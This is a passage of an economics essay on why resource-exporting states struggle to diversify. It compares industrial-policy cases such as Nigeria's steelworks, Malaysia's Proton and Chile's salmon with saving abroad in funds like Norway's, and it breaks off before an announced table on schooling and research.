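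Rising public pay during booms is consistent with the model. Chirkova cites a study that attributed mid-2000s increases in public salaries in seven countries, including Algeria, Nigeria and Venezuela, to high oil prices. This is weak evidence of vote-buying, though, because a government may raise teachers' pay for good reasons. Brazil provides stronger evidence. The state oil company there shares part of its revenue with municipalities, and Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found that the money led to bigger homes for municipal employees but not for other residents.

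Matsen, Natvik and Torvik (2015) use the term "petro populism" for the excessive use of oil revenue to buy support. They point out that even a selfish ruler will want to provide for citizens, because losing office means losing future oil income. Rulers can also buy support with favoured projects, and Robinson and Torvik argued that a loss-making factory can win more loyalty than a profitable one because its workers know that a rival would close it.

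### Two statistical tests

If political incentives matter this much, countries with accountable governments should diversify more. Ross found correlations in that direction among oil producers in the boom of 1998 to 2010, but none was statistically significant.

Ahmadov (2014), in *Blocking the Pathway Out of the Resource Curse*, studied 65 developing countries that had received at least $100 a head in resource rents for three or more years in a row. After adjusting for trade openness and distance from the equator, moving from the least to the most democratic score for 1960–2000 was associated with export concentration 0.31 lower in 2001–2010, on an index from 0 to 1. That is a very large difference, since the average country scored 0.44.

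Diversification may itself lead to democracy, so Ahmadov also estimated the effect using only the differences in democracy predicted by the share of people who speak English or other European languages. The estimate rose to 0.42. But this method relies heavily on Latin America, which has many of the countries with large European-language populations and also has more varied exports than Africa or the Middle East.

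When Ahmadov compared countries and controlled for whether they were in the Middle East and North Africa or in sub-Saharan Africa, the effect of democracy disappeared. It reappeared, with weak statistical support, among 30 countries in those two regions, and also in data that followed all the countries at five-year intervals. Weak rule of law was associated with higher concentration only before Ahmadov controlled for region and rent. Within the two regions, limits on executive power and an effective legislature mattered, but political competition and the general quality of government did not.

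The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. Both found that population and the quality of government explain little. Ahmadov measured how concentrated exports were, which reflects decades of choices by rulers. Ross measured how that concentration changed over twelve years in which the oil price more than quadrupled, outweighing most other influences. Ross's 38 countries also include rich democracies such as Norway and Canada, which accepted more concentrated exports while oil was expensive. A study of so few countries could easily miss a modest effect of politics.

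The histories of individual countries are also evidence against a simple link between democracy and diversification. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958 and was the most democratic country in Latin America in the 1970s, yet by 2010 its exports were among the most concentrated tenth in the world. Ross found seven long-term producers that moved clearly towards more varied exports, and only two of them, New Zealand and Colombia, were well-established electoral democracies for most of the period. Natural gas, sanctions and depleted wells explain why some of the others diversified, but Malaysia did so under a coalition that stayed in power for six decades.

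Dunning's argument would predict such a mixed record, because an average for all autocracies combines rulers as different as Mobutu and Suharto. Neither study tests Dunning's conditions directly. Ahmadov notes that Dunning's three cases only illustrate the theory, and that a ruler who wants to diversify may still fail. But one of Ahmadov's results supports Dunning. Countries with a socialist past had much more concentrated exports, probably because they began with few private firms.

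### When the money runs short

Under Dunning's trade-off, rulers have more reason to diversify when the resource earns less. In the earlier example, the ruler refused new industries that would add 10 in taxes but cut the chance of keeping office from 90% to 75%. If oil income falls from 100 to 40, the ruler's expected income is 36 from refusing and 37.5 from accepting, so the ruler accepts. With these figures, accepting is better for the ruler whenever oil income is below 50.

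Indonesia behaved much like this. Oil and gas supplied about 70% of government revenue in 1981. After prices fell, the government devalued the currency in 1983 and again in 1986, introduced a value-added tax in 1985, and hired a Swiss company to inspect imports because corruption in the ports was hurting exporters. The inspections took bribes away from the state's own customs officers, and a government with plenty of oil money would have had little reason to do that. Saudi Arabia's reforms also followed a fall in the oil price, after 2014.

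Other rulers responded differently. Venezuela's income per head peaked in 1977, and oil prices fell in the 1980s. The country had still built no major new exports by 1998, when it elected Hugo Chávez, the leader of a failed coup in 1992. Mobutu replaced much of the lost copper income with foreign loans and aid, which, like copper income, did not depend on a productive population. A sudden loss of income can make long-term investments less attractive, because a ruler who cannot pay supporters may lose office before any new industry earns money.

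An expected loss may affect policy less than an actual one. In the model of Robinson and colleagues, a ruler who expects higher prices later hires more supporters and extracts more slowly. By the same reasoning, a ruler who expects lower prices sells faster and spends less on staying in power. If the resource in the example brings in 100 before the election and 80 afterwards, the best spending on supporters falls from 15 to 5, and the ruler's chance of winning falls from 70% to 50%. A ruler who is less likely to be in office after a technological shock has less reason to pay for industries that will mature by then.

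Ahmadov's evidence that rulers' expectations affect diversification is weak. Among 42 oil producers, those whose reserves per head grew most between 1981 and 1999 later had slightly more concentrated exports, which is consistent with rulers seeing less need to diversify when they have more oil left. But changes in total rent showed no such link. The incentive to diversify may depend heavily on how long a ruler expects to govern. A monarch who plans to pass the country on to a son has more to lose from a technological shock twenty years away than a president who faces an election next year.

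## The industrial policy explanation: governments backed the wrong industries in the wrong way

Several rulers of oil states spent enormous sums on new industries, so fear of losing power cannot explain every failure. State-owned factories posed little threat to these rulers, because the government could appoint and dismiss the managers. After the oil price roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, Venezuela, Algeria and Nigeria built steelworks and other heavy industry on a scale few developing countries could have afforded. Most of the plants lost money, and economists disagree about the lesson. Some conclude that governments should stop choosing industries and improve conditions for every firm. Others conclude that governments chose badly and sheltered their factories from competition that would have exposed the weak ones.

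### The standard recipe

Economists call a policy horizontal if it helps every industry and vertical if it favours particular ones. The standard advice to oil exporters is almost entirely horizontal. *Efforts of Oil Exporters in the Middle East and North Africa* (Mazarei 2019) lists the usual elements: sound public finances, better regulation and schooling, less corruption in government purchasing, and lower trade barriers. Supporters of this advice argue that officials cannot know which industries will succeed, and that firms will lobby for any favours on offer.

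The IMF now sees a small role for vertical industrial policy. In *Economic Diversification in Developing Countries*, Deléchat, Melina and colleagues (2024) studied six countries, including Gabon and Vietnam, and concluded that industrial policy can support diversification once the basics are in place, but that governments find it hard to get right.

The best statistical case for the recipe is in *Roads to Export Diversification* (Salinas, 2025). Salinas measures the value per head of exports other than fuels and minerals, because oil and copper prices distort concentration indexes. Countries close to large, rich markets export more, so Salinas adds up the GDP of every other country, giving distant ones less weight. This index, together with schooling, the quality of government, infrastructure and openness to trade, explains more than 80% of the differences between countries in these exports.

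Strong exports also make a country rich enough to pay for good schools, so Salinas adjusts for GDP per head. A harder problem is that the calculation leaves out industrial policy. Salinas accepts that capable governments may also run better industrial policies, in which case some of the effect attributed to good government comes from those policies. Lashitew and colleagues found only partial support for the recipe. Education, innovation and access to credit were associated with faster growth in services but not in manufacturing.

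### Cherif and Hasanov's answer

Reda Cherif and Fuad Hasanov, two IMF economists, accept the standard recipe as necessary but think it has rarely diversified an oil exporter's economy by itself. Cherif and Hasanov (2014), in *Soaring of the Gulf Falcons*, mainly blame market failures, in which choices that are profitable for each firm leave the country worse off. Jewell, Hasanov and Cherif (2015), in *Diversifying Oil Economies in the Gulf*, give the example of a firm that would make car engines, but only if others made the bodies, tyres and seats. If every firm waits for the others, nobody makes cars. In an oil state, a firm can open shops instead, because oil money keeps customers coming, but the country learns little from running shops about making goods for export.

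In *The Return of the Policy That Shall Not Be Named*, Cherif and Hasanov (2019) base their remedy on the fast-growing economies of East Asia. They argue that the state should support domestic firms in technically demanding industries beyond what the country already does well, push them to export from the start, and hold them accountable for results. A protected firm can sell poor goods at home for decades, but foreign buyers have no reason to buy them, so officials can use export sales to judge which firms deserve more help. In *Call of Duty*, Cherif, Hasanov and Sarsenbayev (2024) add that the state should back an industry rather than a single firm, let several firms compete in it, and restructure or close those that fail.

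Cherif and Hasanov treat the Gulf monarchies almost as an experiment. These states have excellent roads and ports, low taxes, few trade barriers and almost unlimited access to foreign workers. According to Cherif and colleagues, these advantages mostly helped domestic construction, property and services, while exports other than oil and gas hardly developed. Salinas concludes nearly the opposite, finding that the Gulf's exports per head, excluding fuels and minerals, match those of East Asia's emerging economies, and that the main obstacle to further growth is schooling and governance that lag behind the region's income.

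Part of this disagreement is about measurement. Salinas counts chemicals as non-fuel exports, although Gulf chemical plants run on oil and gas, and small populations raise any per-person figure. The Gulf is also an incomplete test of the recipe, because its states rank well on infrastructure but only in the middle on governance in Cherif and colleagues' comparison. The Gulf's record shows that ports, low taxes and foreign workers are not enough. It does not show what better schools and courts would have done.

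Norway had good schools and courts as well. According to an article on VoxEU, an economics website, Norwegian factory workers earned the highest hourly wages in the world in 2012, about double those in the United States, and Norway's exports had become less sophisticated. This fits Harding and Venables's finding that good government does not protect other exports from a resource boom. The article also describes an industrial policy that worked. From the 1970s the state required foreign oil companies to train local suppliers and to do at least half of the research for each oil field in Norway. Those suppliers later sold abroad, though mostly to other oil producers.

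The two camps agree that countries need to fix both broad policy failures and the market failures of particular industries, a position set out in *Industrial Policy for Growth and Diversification* (Cherif, Hasanov and colleagues, 2022), which Salinas co-wrote. They disagree about how much public money governments should risk on chosen industries. Salinas notes that almost every developing country has tried industrial policy and that the vast majority had no export boom. Cherif and colleagues reply that most of those countries protected firms that sold at home, so their failures are weak evidence about how a policy built on exports would perform.

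A weakness of that reply is that Cherif and Hasanov took their principles from the countries that succeeded. If only those countries count as having followed the principles, no failure could refute the principles. The failed programmes therefore need a closer look.

### Venezuela's metals and Nigeria's steel

Venezuela put much of its new industry in Guayana, a south-eastern region with iron ore, bauxite (aluminium ore) and a river that could supply cheap electricity. President Carlos Andrés Pérez (1974–1979) set out to quadruple the capacity of the state steelworks, SIDOR, to 4.8 million tonnes a year. In 1978 the state opened a large aluminium smelter, Venalum, with Japanese partners. State companies borrowed abroad to pay for these and other projects, even though oil was earning more than ever. Venezuela's foreign debt rose from under $2 billion in 1970 to more than $30 billion in 1982,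 partly because of private borrowing.

The aluminium smelters created a new export, which by the late 1980s earned more than any other except oil. But it earned only a small fraction of what oil did and depended on electricity that the state sold very cheaply. SIDOR ran well below its new capacity and made heavy losses in the 1980s. The government sold it in 1997, President Hugo Chávez took it back in 2008, and its output then collapsed along with the rest of the economy.

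Nigeria got far less for its money. In 1979 it hired a Soviet state company to build a steelworks at Ajaokuta, far inland on the Niger river, with a first stage of 1.3 million tonnes a year. The works needed imported coking coal, but the railway to the coast at Warri opened only in 2020. Common estimates of the cost are about $5 billion to $8 billion. By 2024 the blast furnace had never operated.

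A smaller steelworks near Warri opened in 1982 and seldom reached a quarter of its one-million-tonne capacity. It was meant to supply rolling mills at Oshogbo, Jos and Katsina, which the government had placed hundreds of kilometres apart. This gave several regions a share of the project but made transport expensive. Then oil income fell, and the state could no longer pay contractors on time or import enough spare parts.

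Neither government made exports a condition of support, and both kept loss-making plants that a private owner would probably have closed. This fits Cherif and Hasanov's account, but Nigeria's failure fits the standard recipe just as well, because the country also lacked reliable power, railways and honest contracting. State ownership alone does not explain the losses. South Korea's state steelmaker, POSCO, began production in 1973, made a profit from its first year and soon exported, although Korea had to import its ore and coking coal. POSCO had a deep-water port and nearby customers.

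### Indonesia before and after the price fall

Indonesia also built a steelworks with its oil money, but it spent heavily on the countryside. It paid for irrigation, cheap fertiliser and roads, and it built more than 61,000 primary schools between 1973 and 1979. In 1978, while oil revenue was still high, it devalued the rupiah by a third, which helped farmers and factories that exported.

The bigger changes followed the loss of oil income. When prices weakened in 1983, the government shelved several large refinery and petrochemical projects. In May 1986, a few months after the oil price had halved, it let exporters import their materials duty-free and without going through firms that held import monopolies. Lashitew and colleagues add that it gradually lowered tariffs, stopped subsidising credit and made it easier to open a bank. Together with the devaluations of 1983 and 1986 and the customs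 reform, these measures made exporting profitable, and textile and shoe exports grew within a few years. The new factories could also draw on the schools and roads the state had built with its oil money. The share of Indonesians in poverty fell from 45% in 1970 to about 11% by 1996.

Most of this was horizontal policy, and Indonesia's attempts to choose industries had a mixed record. From 1980 the state phased in a ban on log exports, which made the country the world's largest exporter of tropical plywood but wasted a lot of timber and forest. It also subsidised an aircraft maker until the IMF rescue of 1998, but the company never won many foreign customers.

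### Malaysia's chips and cars

Malaysia's electronics industry began after Penang, an island that had depended on trade, lost its free-port status in 1969. Many people there had no work. A 1971 law created zones where firms could import parts and export finished goods without paying duty. The first large zone opened in Penang in 1972, and Intel chose it for its first factory outside the United States. The government also offered tax holidays and kept unions weak.

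When these factories arrived, rubber prices had been falling for years, but Malaysia did not yet earn much from oil. By the time oil prices collapsed in 1986, it had been exporting electronics for more than a decade, so it had diversified well before it lost oil income. The government then relaxed its limits on foreign ownership, and a new wave of electronics firms arrived.

Even so, Jewell and colleagues estimate that Malaysia took more than twenty years to match advanced countries in export sophistication. Cherif and colleagues add that foreign firms imported the most critical parts, and that few Malaysian technology firms developed around them. South Korea relied on its own conglomerates, which took longer and cost more but left Korean firms in control of the technology.

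Malaysia tried to build a car industry as Korea had. In 1983 Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad's government founded Proton, a national car company, with technology from Mitsubishi of Japan. High duties on rival cars gave Proton more than half the Malaysian market for many years. It exported little, and its share fell below 15% once buyers had better alternatives. In 2016 a minister put the state's total help at about 14 billion ringgit, including taxes it never collected. The Chinese carmaker Geely bought 49.9% of the company in 2017, and sales later recovered.

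Hyundai, the Korean carmaker, also began with Mitsubishi technology and a protected home market. But it exported its first model from 1976, and Korea's government pressed its big firms to sell abroad in return for cheap credit. The contrast with Proton is some of the best evidence for Cherif and Hasanov's argument about exports. However, Malaysia had a much smaller home market and far fewer engineers than Korea, so Proton might have struggled even under the same pressure to export.

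### Salmon in Chile

Chile's salmon industry has become a test case in the argument over free markets. The economist Milton Friedman called the country's growth under the military government of 1973–1990 a miracle of the free market. *Chile's Export Diversification since 1960* (Lebdioui, 2019) traces the origins of Chile's new exports and finds that the state was involved in all of them.

Salmon are not native to Chile. In 1969 the government began a joint project with Japan to introduce them. Chile hoped to relieve poverty among fishermen in the south, and Japan's fishing industry needed a source outside the waters that the United States and the Soviet Union had restricted. The project ran for twenty years, and its findings were made freely available. In the early 1980s Fundación Chile, a partly public technology institute, set up a commercial salmon farm to show that the business could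 be profitable. It sold the farm to a Japanese company in 1988, by which time private firms were entering the industry in large numbers. Chile is now the second-largest salmon exporter after Norway.

Chile spent much less on salmon than Malaysia spent on its car, and it left the industry to competing firms that had to export because few Chileans ate salmon. The state also sold its own salmon farm once the business worked. It was less successful at regulating the industry, and a virus that spread through crowded farms from 2007 wiped out well over half of the output of Atlantic salmon, the main species.

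Salinas agrees that Chile succeeded but credits its schooling, good government and open trade. Chile's exports per head, excluding fuels and minerals, compare well with those of East Asia's emerging economies, despite its distance from the main markets. The comparison understates Chile's achievement, because about 88% of the value of those exports is produced at home, compared with around 60% for Malaysia, whose factories import many of their parts.

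The dispute is partly about labels. Salinas accepts public research and export promotion for particular sectors, and objects mainly to tax breaks, cheap loans and protection. Most of the help that salmon farmers received was the kind Salinas accepts. The weak peso of the late 1980s and a cold, sheltered coast much like Norway's also helped them.

Chile developed its salmon industry before any loss of its copper market. Copper still earned more than half of the country's export income fifty years after the salmon project began. But salmon took about twenty years to go from the first public funding to large exports, roughly as long as Malaysia needed. A government with ten years' warning of a technological shock could not count on repeating either success.

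### Oman and Laos

Oman and Laos had the fastest manufacturing growth in Lashitew and colleagues' ranking of 42 countries, but they achieved it in very different ways. Oman's government directed development through a series of plans. It put part of its oil revenue into a reserve fund from 1980, built infrastructure, and owned all or part of the main refining and gas companies. Yet Oman had far fewer university students and new firms, and far less research, than countries with similar incomes.

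Laos had little oil money and few skilled workers. Its communist government began to open the economy in the mid-1980s after a decade of disappointing socialist policy, not after a loss of resource income. The government freed prices, let in foreign investors, joined the Southeast Asian free trade area in 1997 and later opened special industrial zones. Japanese firms such as Nikon came for low wages and cheap power. Exports of camera parts and similar equipment grew from almost nothing in 2013 to about $300 million in 2015.

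Neither country fits either model well. Oman gained factories without the skills and new firms that the standard recipe calls for. It also faced little export pressure, because its new manufacturing was largely processed oil and gas. Laos opened its economy, as the recipe advises, but remained short of skills and credit and relied on foreign firms, contrary to Cherif and Hasanov's advice. In 2018 Laotians held only 34% of the jobs in the special zones.

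Lashitew and colleagues conclude that the successful countries followed no single formula. Indonesia, Oman and Laos did share a political leadership that stayed in place for decades and kept its promises to the investors it favoured. Lashitew and colleagues doubt that such arrangements last, because favoured firms face little competition. Indonesia's politically connected banks, for example, helped bring down the economy in 1997.

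### Other explanations for the successes

Location helped the Asian countries that succeeded. The yen nearly doubled in value against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, and Japanese manufacturers moved production to cheaper countries nearby. Taiwanese and Korean firms soon did the same. Malaysia and Indonesia were opening further to foreign investors just as these firms were looking for sites, and Laos later benefited in the same way from growth in Thailand, China and Vietnam. Nigeria had no such neighbours. Venezuela was close to the United States, the largest market in the world, but attracted few export factories, so being near a rich market was not enough.

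Wages help to explain the difference. In the late 1970s Venezuela was among the richest countries in Latin America, and few firms would have chosen to make shirts there. Indonesian wages were a small fraction of Venezuela's, and the oil boom had raised them much less because Indonesia had far more people to share the money. In 1981, near the peak of the oil price, Indonesia's oil and gas exports came to less than $150 per person, compared with more than $10,000 in Saudi Arabia. Indonesia therefore had less oil income per person to replace and milder Dutch disease to overcome.

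Most of the successful countries also had other natural resources, so a desert state cannot copy what they did. Malaysia had palm oil, Indonesia had timber and rubber, and Chile's main new exports were salmon, fruit, wine and forest products.

Policy still mattered, as Myanmar shows. It had cheap labour, timber and gas in the same region as Indonesia and Malaysia, but its military rulers kept the economy largely closed for decades, and it had few export factories before the 2010s. So the evidence for openness and basic public services is fairly strong among countries with modest resource rent per head. Neither the standard recipe nor Cherif and Hasanov's policy has yet produced a clear success in countries with high rent per head, but the Gulf states carried out only part of the recipe, and no large oil exporter has tried Korean-style export discipline for long.

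Cherif and colleagues argue that governments should spend heavily on new industries anyway, because the possible loss is so large. In effect, they multiply the chance of a lasting fall in oil income by the share of income lost and the number of years the fall lasts. A 10% chance of losing half of it for twenty years gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1. A government that is 90% sure its oil income will last should therefore still invest one year's exports, or $200–300 billion for Saudi Arabia. With a 50% chance of losing 80% over the same period, the figure rises to eight years' exports.

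The calculation counts a dollar lost in twenty years the same as a dollar today, which increases the spending it justifies. It also assumes that the new industries will succeed. If only one programme in four replaced the lost income, the justified spending would fall to a quarter, and the steelworks of the 1970s give little reason to expect a higher success rate.

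## The case for saving abroad instead of building new industries

A government that doubts it can choose the right industries at home can instead invest its oil or mining revenue in thousands of foreign stocks and bonds and live on the returns. Supporters of this policy see extraction as swapping one asset for another. A country with most of its wealth in one commodity already holds a very risky portfolio, and a state steelworks adds another large risk.

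Saving abroad also helps protect against technological shocks, because the gains from an invention often go to companies whose shares anyone can buy. If Chile had put part of its nitrate duty into foreign shares before 1914, it could have owned part of the chemical industry that later ruined its nitrate works. War and the German inflation of 1923 would probably have wiped out much of that investment, so a fund has to spread its money across countries as well as companies.

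### Deposits, withdrawals and foreign assets

A savings fund needs rules for deposits and withdrawals, and limits on what it may buy. The usual model is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. The government pays all its net oil and gas income into the fund, then withdraws enough to cover the gap between its other revenue and its spending. The original 2026 budget put the oil and gas income at 521 billion kroner and the gap at 452 billion, which left 69 billion to save, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*.

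This deposit rule prevents a common kind of false saving. If a government deposits 10 a year from its oil income but borrows 15 a year to cover a deficit, its fund grows while its net financial assets fall by 5 a year.

Since 2001, Norway's spending rule has allowed the government to spend, over time, only the fund's expected real return (the return after inflation), so that the fund keeps its purchasing power. The finance ministry estimated that return at 4% and lowered it to 3% from the 2018 budget. The 3% is a long-run guideline, so governments can spend more in a recession and should spread cuts over several years if the fund's value drops. To leave room for this, the ministry reckons they should spend about 2.7% in normal times.

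Norway's fund invests only abroad, while Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund invests mostly at home. The Norwegian rule is described in *The investments*, a half-year report by Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund. Dollars that go straight into foreign shares do not cause Dutch disease. Bringing the money home later squeezes other exporters, but the state can do that at a steady pace instead of following the oil price. Harding and Venables estimate that resource exporters save 3 cents of each resource dollar abroad, which suggests that few have saved on Norway's scale.

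### How large a fund has to be

A fund that earns a real return r can pay an income R every year forever if its size is R/r. To replace rent worth 25% of national output at a 3% return, a state needs a fund of about 8.3 times its yearly output (0.25/0.03). It needs 5.6 times its output at a 4.5% return and 12.5 times at 2%. If output grows by 1% a year and the fund's income has to keep up, the state must reinvest a third of the 3% return, which raises the requirement from 8.3 to 12.5 times output.

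A state that saves part of its rent has less spending to replace. If it saves half, the fund's annual return has to match only the other half. If rent and output stay constant after inflation, and the fund earns 3% a year and reinvests everything, a state that saves a share s of its rent can replace the rent it spends after ln(1/s)/ln(1.03) years.

| Share of rent saved | Years until returns equal the rent being spent | Size of the fund by then, if rent is 25% of output |
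|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47 | 6.3 times output |
| 50% | 23 | 4.2 times output |
| 75% | 10 | 2.1 times output |

A government with ten years of lead time would therefore have to save three-quarters of its rent, starting at the first warning. Chile had between 6 and 21 years, so it would have had to save 84% of the nitrate duty its budget depended on with the shortest lead time, and 54% with the longest.

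Norway's fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster NRK. The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* puts this year's spending of fund money at 12.6% of the output of mainland Norway, which excludes offshore oil and gas. That spending is 579 billion kroner, which implies that mainland output is about 4,600 billion and the fund is about 4.8 times as large. This is well below the ratio of 8.3, but Norway has less rent to replace. A 3% return on the fund would be about 660 billion kroner a year, close to the 664 billion that the finance ministry expected the state to earn from oil and gas in 2025.

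Kuwait started saving earlier, with an investment board in London in 1953. From 1976 it put at least 10% of state revenue each year into a Future Generations Fund. It does not publish the total, but outside estimates in 2025 were about $1 trillion, more than six times its GDP of around $160 billion. Three percent of that each year would be about 19% of GDP. Kuwait's oil rent has usually been a quarter of GDP or more, so Kuwait is further than Norway from replacing its rent, even though its savings are larger relative to GDP.

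Kuwait has also suddenly lost nearly all its oil income. When Iraq occupied the country in 1990, the government in exile lived on its foreign investments, and it later used them to help pay for the war and reconstruction. By most estimates this consumed more than half of the savings. They supported Kuwait for a few years until oil exports resumed, but exports would not resume after a technological shock.

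### Norway's exposure to share prices

Since 1996 Norway's government has paid 6,285 billion kroner into the fund and withdrawn 687 billion. Investment returns had added 15,210 billion by June 2026, and a weaker krone explains most of the rest of the fund's value. The real return since 1998 has averaged 4.51% a year after costs, above the 3% assumed in the spending rule. DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026) reports that Nicolai Tangen, the fund's chief executive, has called the period of low taxes, inflation and interest rates behind these gains "abnormal".

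Fund money's share of state spending rose from 21.5% in 2024 to 26.8% in the original budget for 2026. For 2027 the government proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion, according to the same magazine's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). The percentage of the fund spent each year has hardly changed recently, but the fund more than doubled in value between 2020 and 2026. The same rule therefore now permits far more spending, which can put more pressure on Norwegian factories.

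Norway has in effect traded much of its dependence on the oil price for dependence on share prices. Shares make up 72% of its sovereign wealth fund, and technology companies make up 32% of those shares. The ten largest holdings account for a fifth of the whole fund and American investments for 55%, according to Fortune (2026). In June, its stakes in Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC were worth $233 billion, about a tenth of the fund, summed from figures in The Standard's *Norway wealth fund posts record US184b profit in H1*. Energy companies make up only 2.9% of the shares, so an invention that replaced oil would do the fund little direct harm.

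A collapse in AI shares would have a much larger effect. In 2025 Norges Bank, the central bank, modelled a case in which AI does not bring the productivity gains investors expect, and estimated that the fund would lose 35% of its value. In a similar test a year earlier, when the stock market was less concentrated, the estimated loss was 18%. A 35% fall from the September value would leave about 14,300 billion kroner. Three per cent of that is about 430 billion, some 180 billion less than the government proposed to spend in 2027. The gap equals about 8% of the 2026 state budget. If share prices did not recover, the government would have to close it through gradual cuts or higher taxes.

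Norges Bank still advises against a cap on single companies or sectors. Caps on companies would have lowered returns since 1994, and a cap on technology would miss companies in other sectors whose share prices also depend on AI. Concentration in the American stock market peaked in the late 1960s and around 2000, and roughly a decade of weak returns followed each peak, but the bank considers two cases too few to draw a conclusion. The fund is also too big to sell its holdings quickly. Karin Thorburn, a finance professor who sat on a government commission on the fund, told DW that its managers have "almost no room to deviate from the index or actively hedge".

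Foreign assets also carry a political risk. That commission thought other states might be more likely to freeze or confiscate the fund's assets than those of a private investor. Western governments froze much of Libya's fund in 2011 and about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Neither case resembles Norway's position, but an oil state with powerful enemies cannot count on keeping access to all its foreign assets.

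### How Nauru and Nigeria lost their savings

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, depended on phosphate, a rock that manufacturers turn into fertiliser. After independence in 1968, the state put part of the income into the Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust because it knew the deposits would run out. By common estimates, the trust held about 1.3 billion Australian dollars in 1991. A 3% real return would have given each inhabitant a modest but permanent income of about A$3,900 a year.

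Nauru's trustees bought hotels and office buildings, including a 52-storey tower in Melbourne. A spread of shares and bonds would have been safer and easier to check. Fraudsters took some of the money, and in 1993 Nauru financed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. The state's deficits probably did more damage than these famous mistakes. The government levied no income tax and kept a large, loss-making airline. As phosphate income fell, it borrowed against the trust's property to keep spending. By 2002 the trust was worth perhaps A$138 million, and in 2004 creditors seized the Melbourne tower and other buildings. Nauru had no rule like Norway's deposit rule, which automatically counts a government's debts against its savings. When Nauru founded a new trust in 2015, it gave the contributing foreign donors a say in running it.

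Nigeria emptied a stabilisation fund, which holds money for a few years to smooth out price swings. From 2004 the government assumed a cautious oil price in its budget and put any revenue above that level into an Excess Crude Account. The account held about $20 billion in late 2008 and less than $4 billion in 2010. Part of that fall was legitimate, because the oil price had crashed and the account was meant for slumps. But the balance also fell from about $11 billion to less than $3 billion during 2013, when oil sold for more than $100 a barrel. In 2023 it was below half a million dollars.

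The main reason was legal and political. Nigeria's constitution divides oil revenue among the federal, state and local governments, so state governors argued that the federal government had no right to hold any back. Each governor also had reason to press for a payout, because money one state left in the account could end up in another's budget.

Even a ruler who controls a fund alone may not want to keep it full, because saved money, like oil left underground in the model of Robinson and colleagues, is worth less to a ruler who may lose office. A full fund also makes office more attractive to rivals. Norway's governments can save partly because the parties that might replace them broadly accept the same rule. Kuwait's ruling family has a reason to save because it expects to still be in power in thirty years.

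### Jobs, skills and rent per head

Investing in foreign shares creates hardly any jobs at home, and only around 700 people run Norway's fund. Norwegians' jobs come from other sources, including the shipping, fishing and metal industries that the country built before it found oil. In Kuwait, the great majority of working citizens work for the state, and foreigners do most private-sector work. If oil lost its value, Kuwait's fund could keep paying many of those state salaries, but it would not give Kuwaitis the experience to start exporting something else.

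A fund also leaves the political problem in place. A state that lives on dividends is still a kind of rentier state, and its rulers have no more reason to encourage other industries than they had when it lived on oil.

A simpler obstacle for most exporters is that they earn too little per person. Indonesia's oil and gas income in 1981 was under $150 per person. If it had earned and saved that much every year for 23 years, the fund would then have returned only the same amount each year. Indonesia instead spent part of the money on primary schools, and its later factories needed workers who could read. Paul Collier, Rick van der Ploeg, Michael Spence and Anthony Venables argued in 2010 that poor countries should generally not copy Norway, because a road or power line in a place with few of them can earn far more than a fund's 3%. Their argument depends on the state building the road well,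 and such projects often fail, as Nigeria's steelworks did.

Timor-Leste copied Norway in 2005 by creating a petroleum fund, with a guideline of spending 3% a year of its petroleum wealth, which includes the income still expected from the fields. The law lets the government exceed the guideline if it explains the reasons to parliament, and the government has exceeded it in most years since. The fund has about $18 billion, which is large relative to the country's economy but only around $13,000 per person. The main gas field has stopped producing, and at recent rates of spending the money could run out in the 2030s.

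### Do funds make governments more disciplined?

Governments with savings funds tend to handle resource income more carefully than those without. This may be because the funds work, or only because careful governments set them up. Norway could make its first deposit in 1996 because its budget was already in surplus. Its parliament and civil service were much older than its oil industry. Botswana, which also saves abroad, was known for careful budgeting before it had a large fund.

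In 2001, four IMF economists, Jeffrey Davis, Rolando Ossowski, James Daniel and Steven Barnett, found that public spending followed resource income less closely in countries with resource funds. In several of those countries, though, spending had been just as steady before the fund existed, which suggested that already prudent governments had set up the funds. A larger IMF study that Ossowski led in 2008 also found no statistically significant effect of oil funds on budgets.

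Naotaka Sugawara's 2014 IMF study is more favourable. Among 68 resource-rich countries from 1988 to 2012, it found that government spending was about 13% less volatile in those with stabilisation funds, after adjusting for differences such as institutional quality. Such adjustments cannot fully capture whether a finance minister wants to save. Steadying spending is also a narrower achievement than building a fund large enough to replace the resource.

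Chad is a better test of whether a fund can restrain a government that does not want one, because the idea came largely from outside. The World Bank helped finance an oil pipeline on condition that Chad saved 10% of its direct oil revenue for future generations. Exports began in 2003, and by early 2006 Chad had abolished the savings fund and allowed more of the money to be spent on purposes including security. The World Bank suspended its loans, but by then Chad was earning enough from oil to repay what it owed on the pipeline early, which it did in 2008.

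## Technology hubs, universities and scholarships

A savings fund can replace a country's income, but it doesn't give people the skills to make new things. Several resource exporters have therefore also spent resource rents on universities, scholarships and technology parks. They wanted a knowledge economy, based on research and skilled work, and began spending before many local firms were looking for scientists. Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Ecuador and Kazakhstan started such programmes before the oil price fell in mid-2014, so some results are now visible.

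### How a university could lead to new exports

The state pays for a campus or for study abroad. Graduates use their skills at existing companies or start their own, and in time these companies sell goods and services to foreigners. Only these exports bring in foreign currency to replace lost resource income.

This chain can break at several points. If no company at home needs a physicist, the physicist emigrates or takes an office job. If a ministry pays more than a company for shorter hours, ambitious graduates join the ministry. Foreign professors may take their knowledge with them when their contracts end. A project that one leader champions may lose its budget under the next leader, long before its first companies have grown.

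The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose half of 1,000 graduates stay in the country, a third of those join private companies, and a quarter of those work for exporters. Only about 40 of the 1,000 then reach an exporting firm. The state could raise that to about 80 by doubling the size of the university, but the number would rise as much if private jobs attracted two-thirds of the graduates who stay.

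### Research and schooling in resource-rich countries

Lashitew and colleagues compared the 42 countries' resource wealth in the 1970s with their average schooling, research and infrastructure between 1981 and 2014. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Only the five correlations above 0.3 or below −0.3 are statistically significant.

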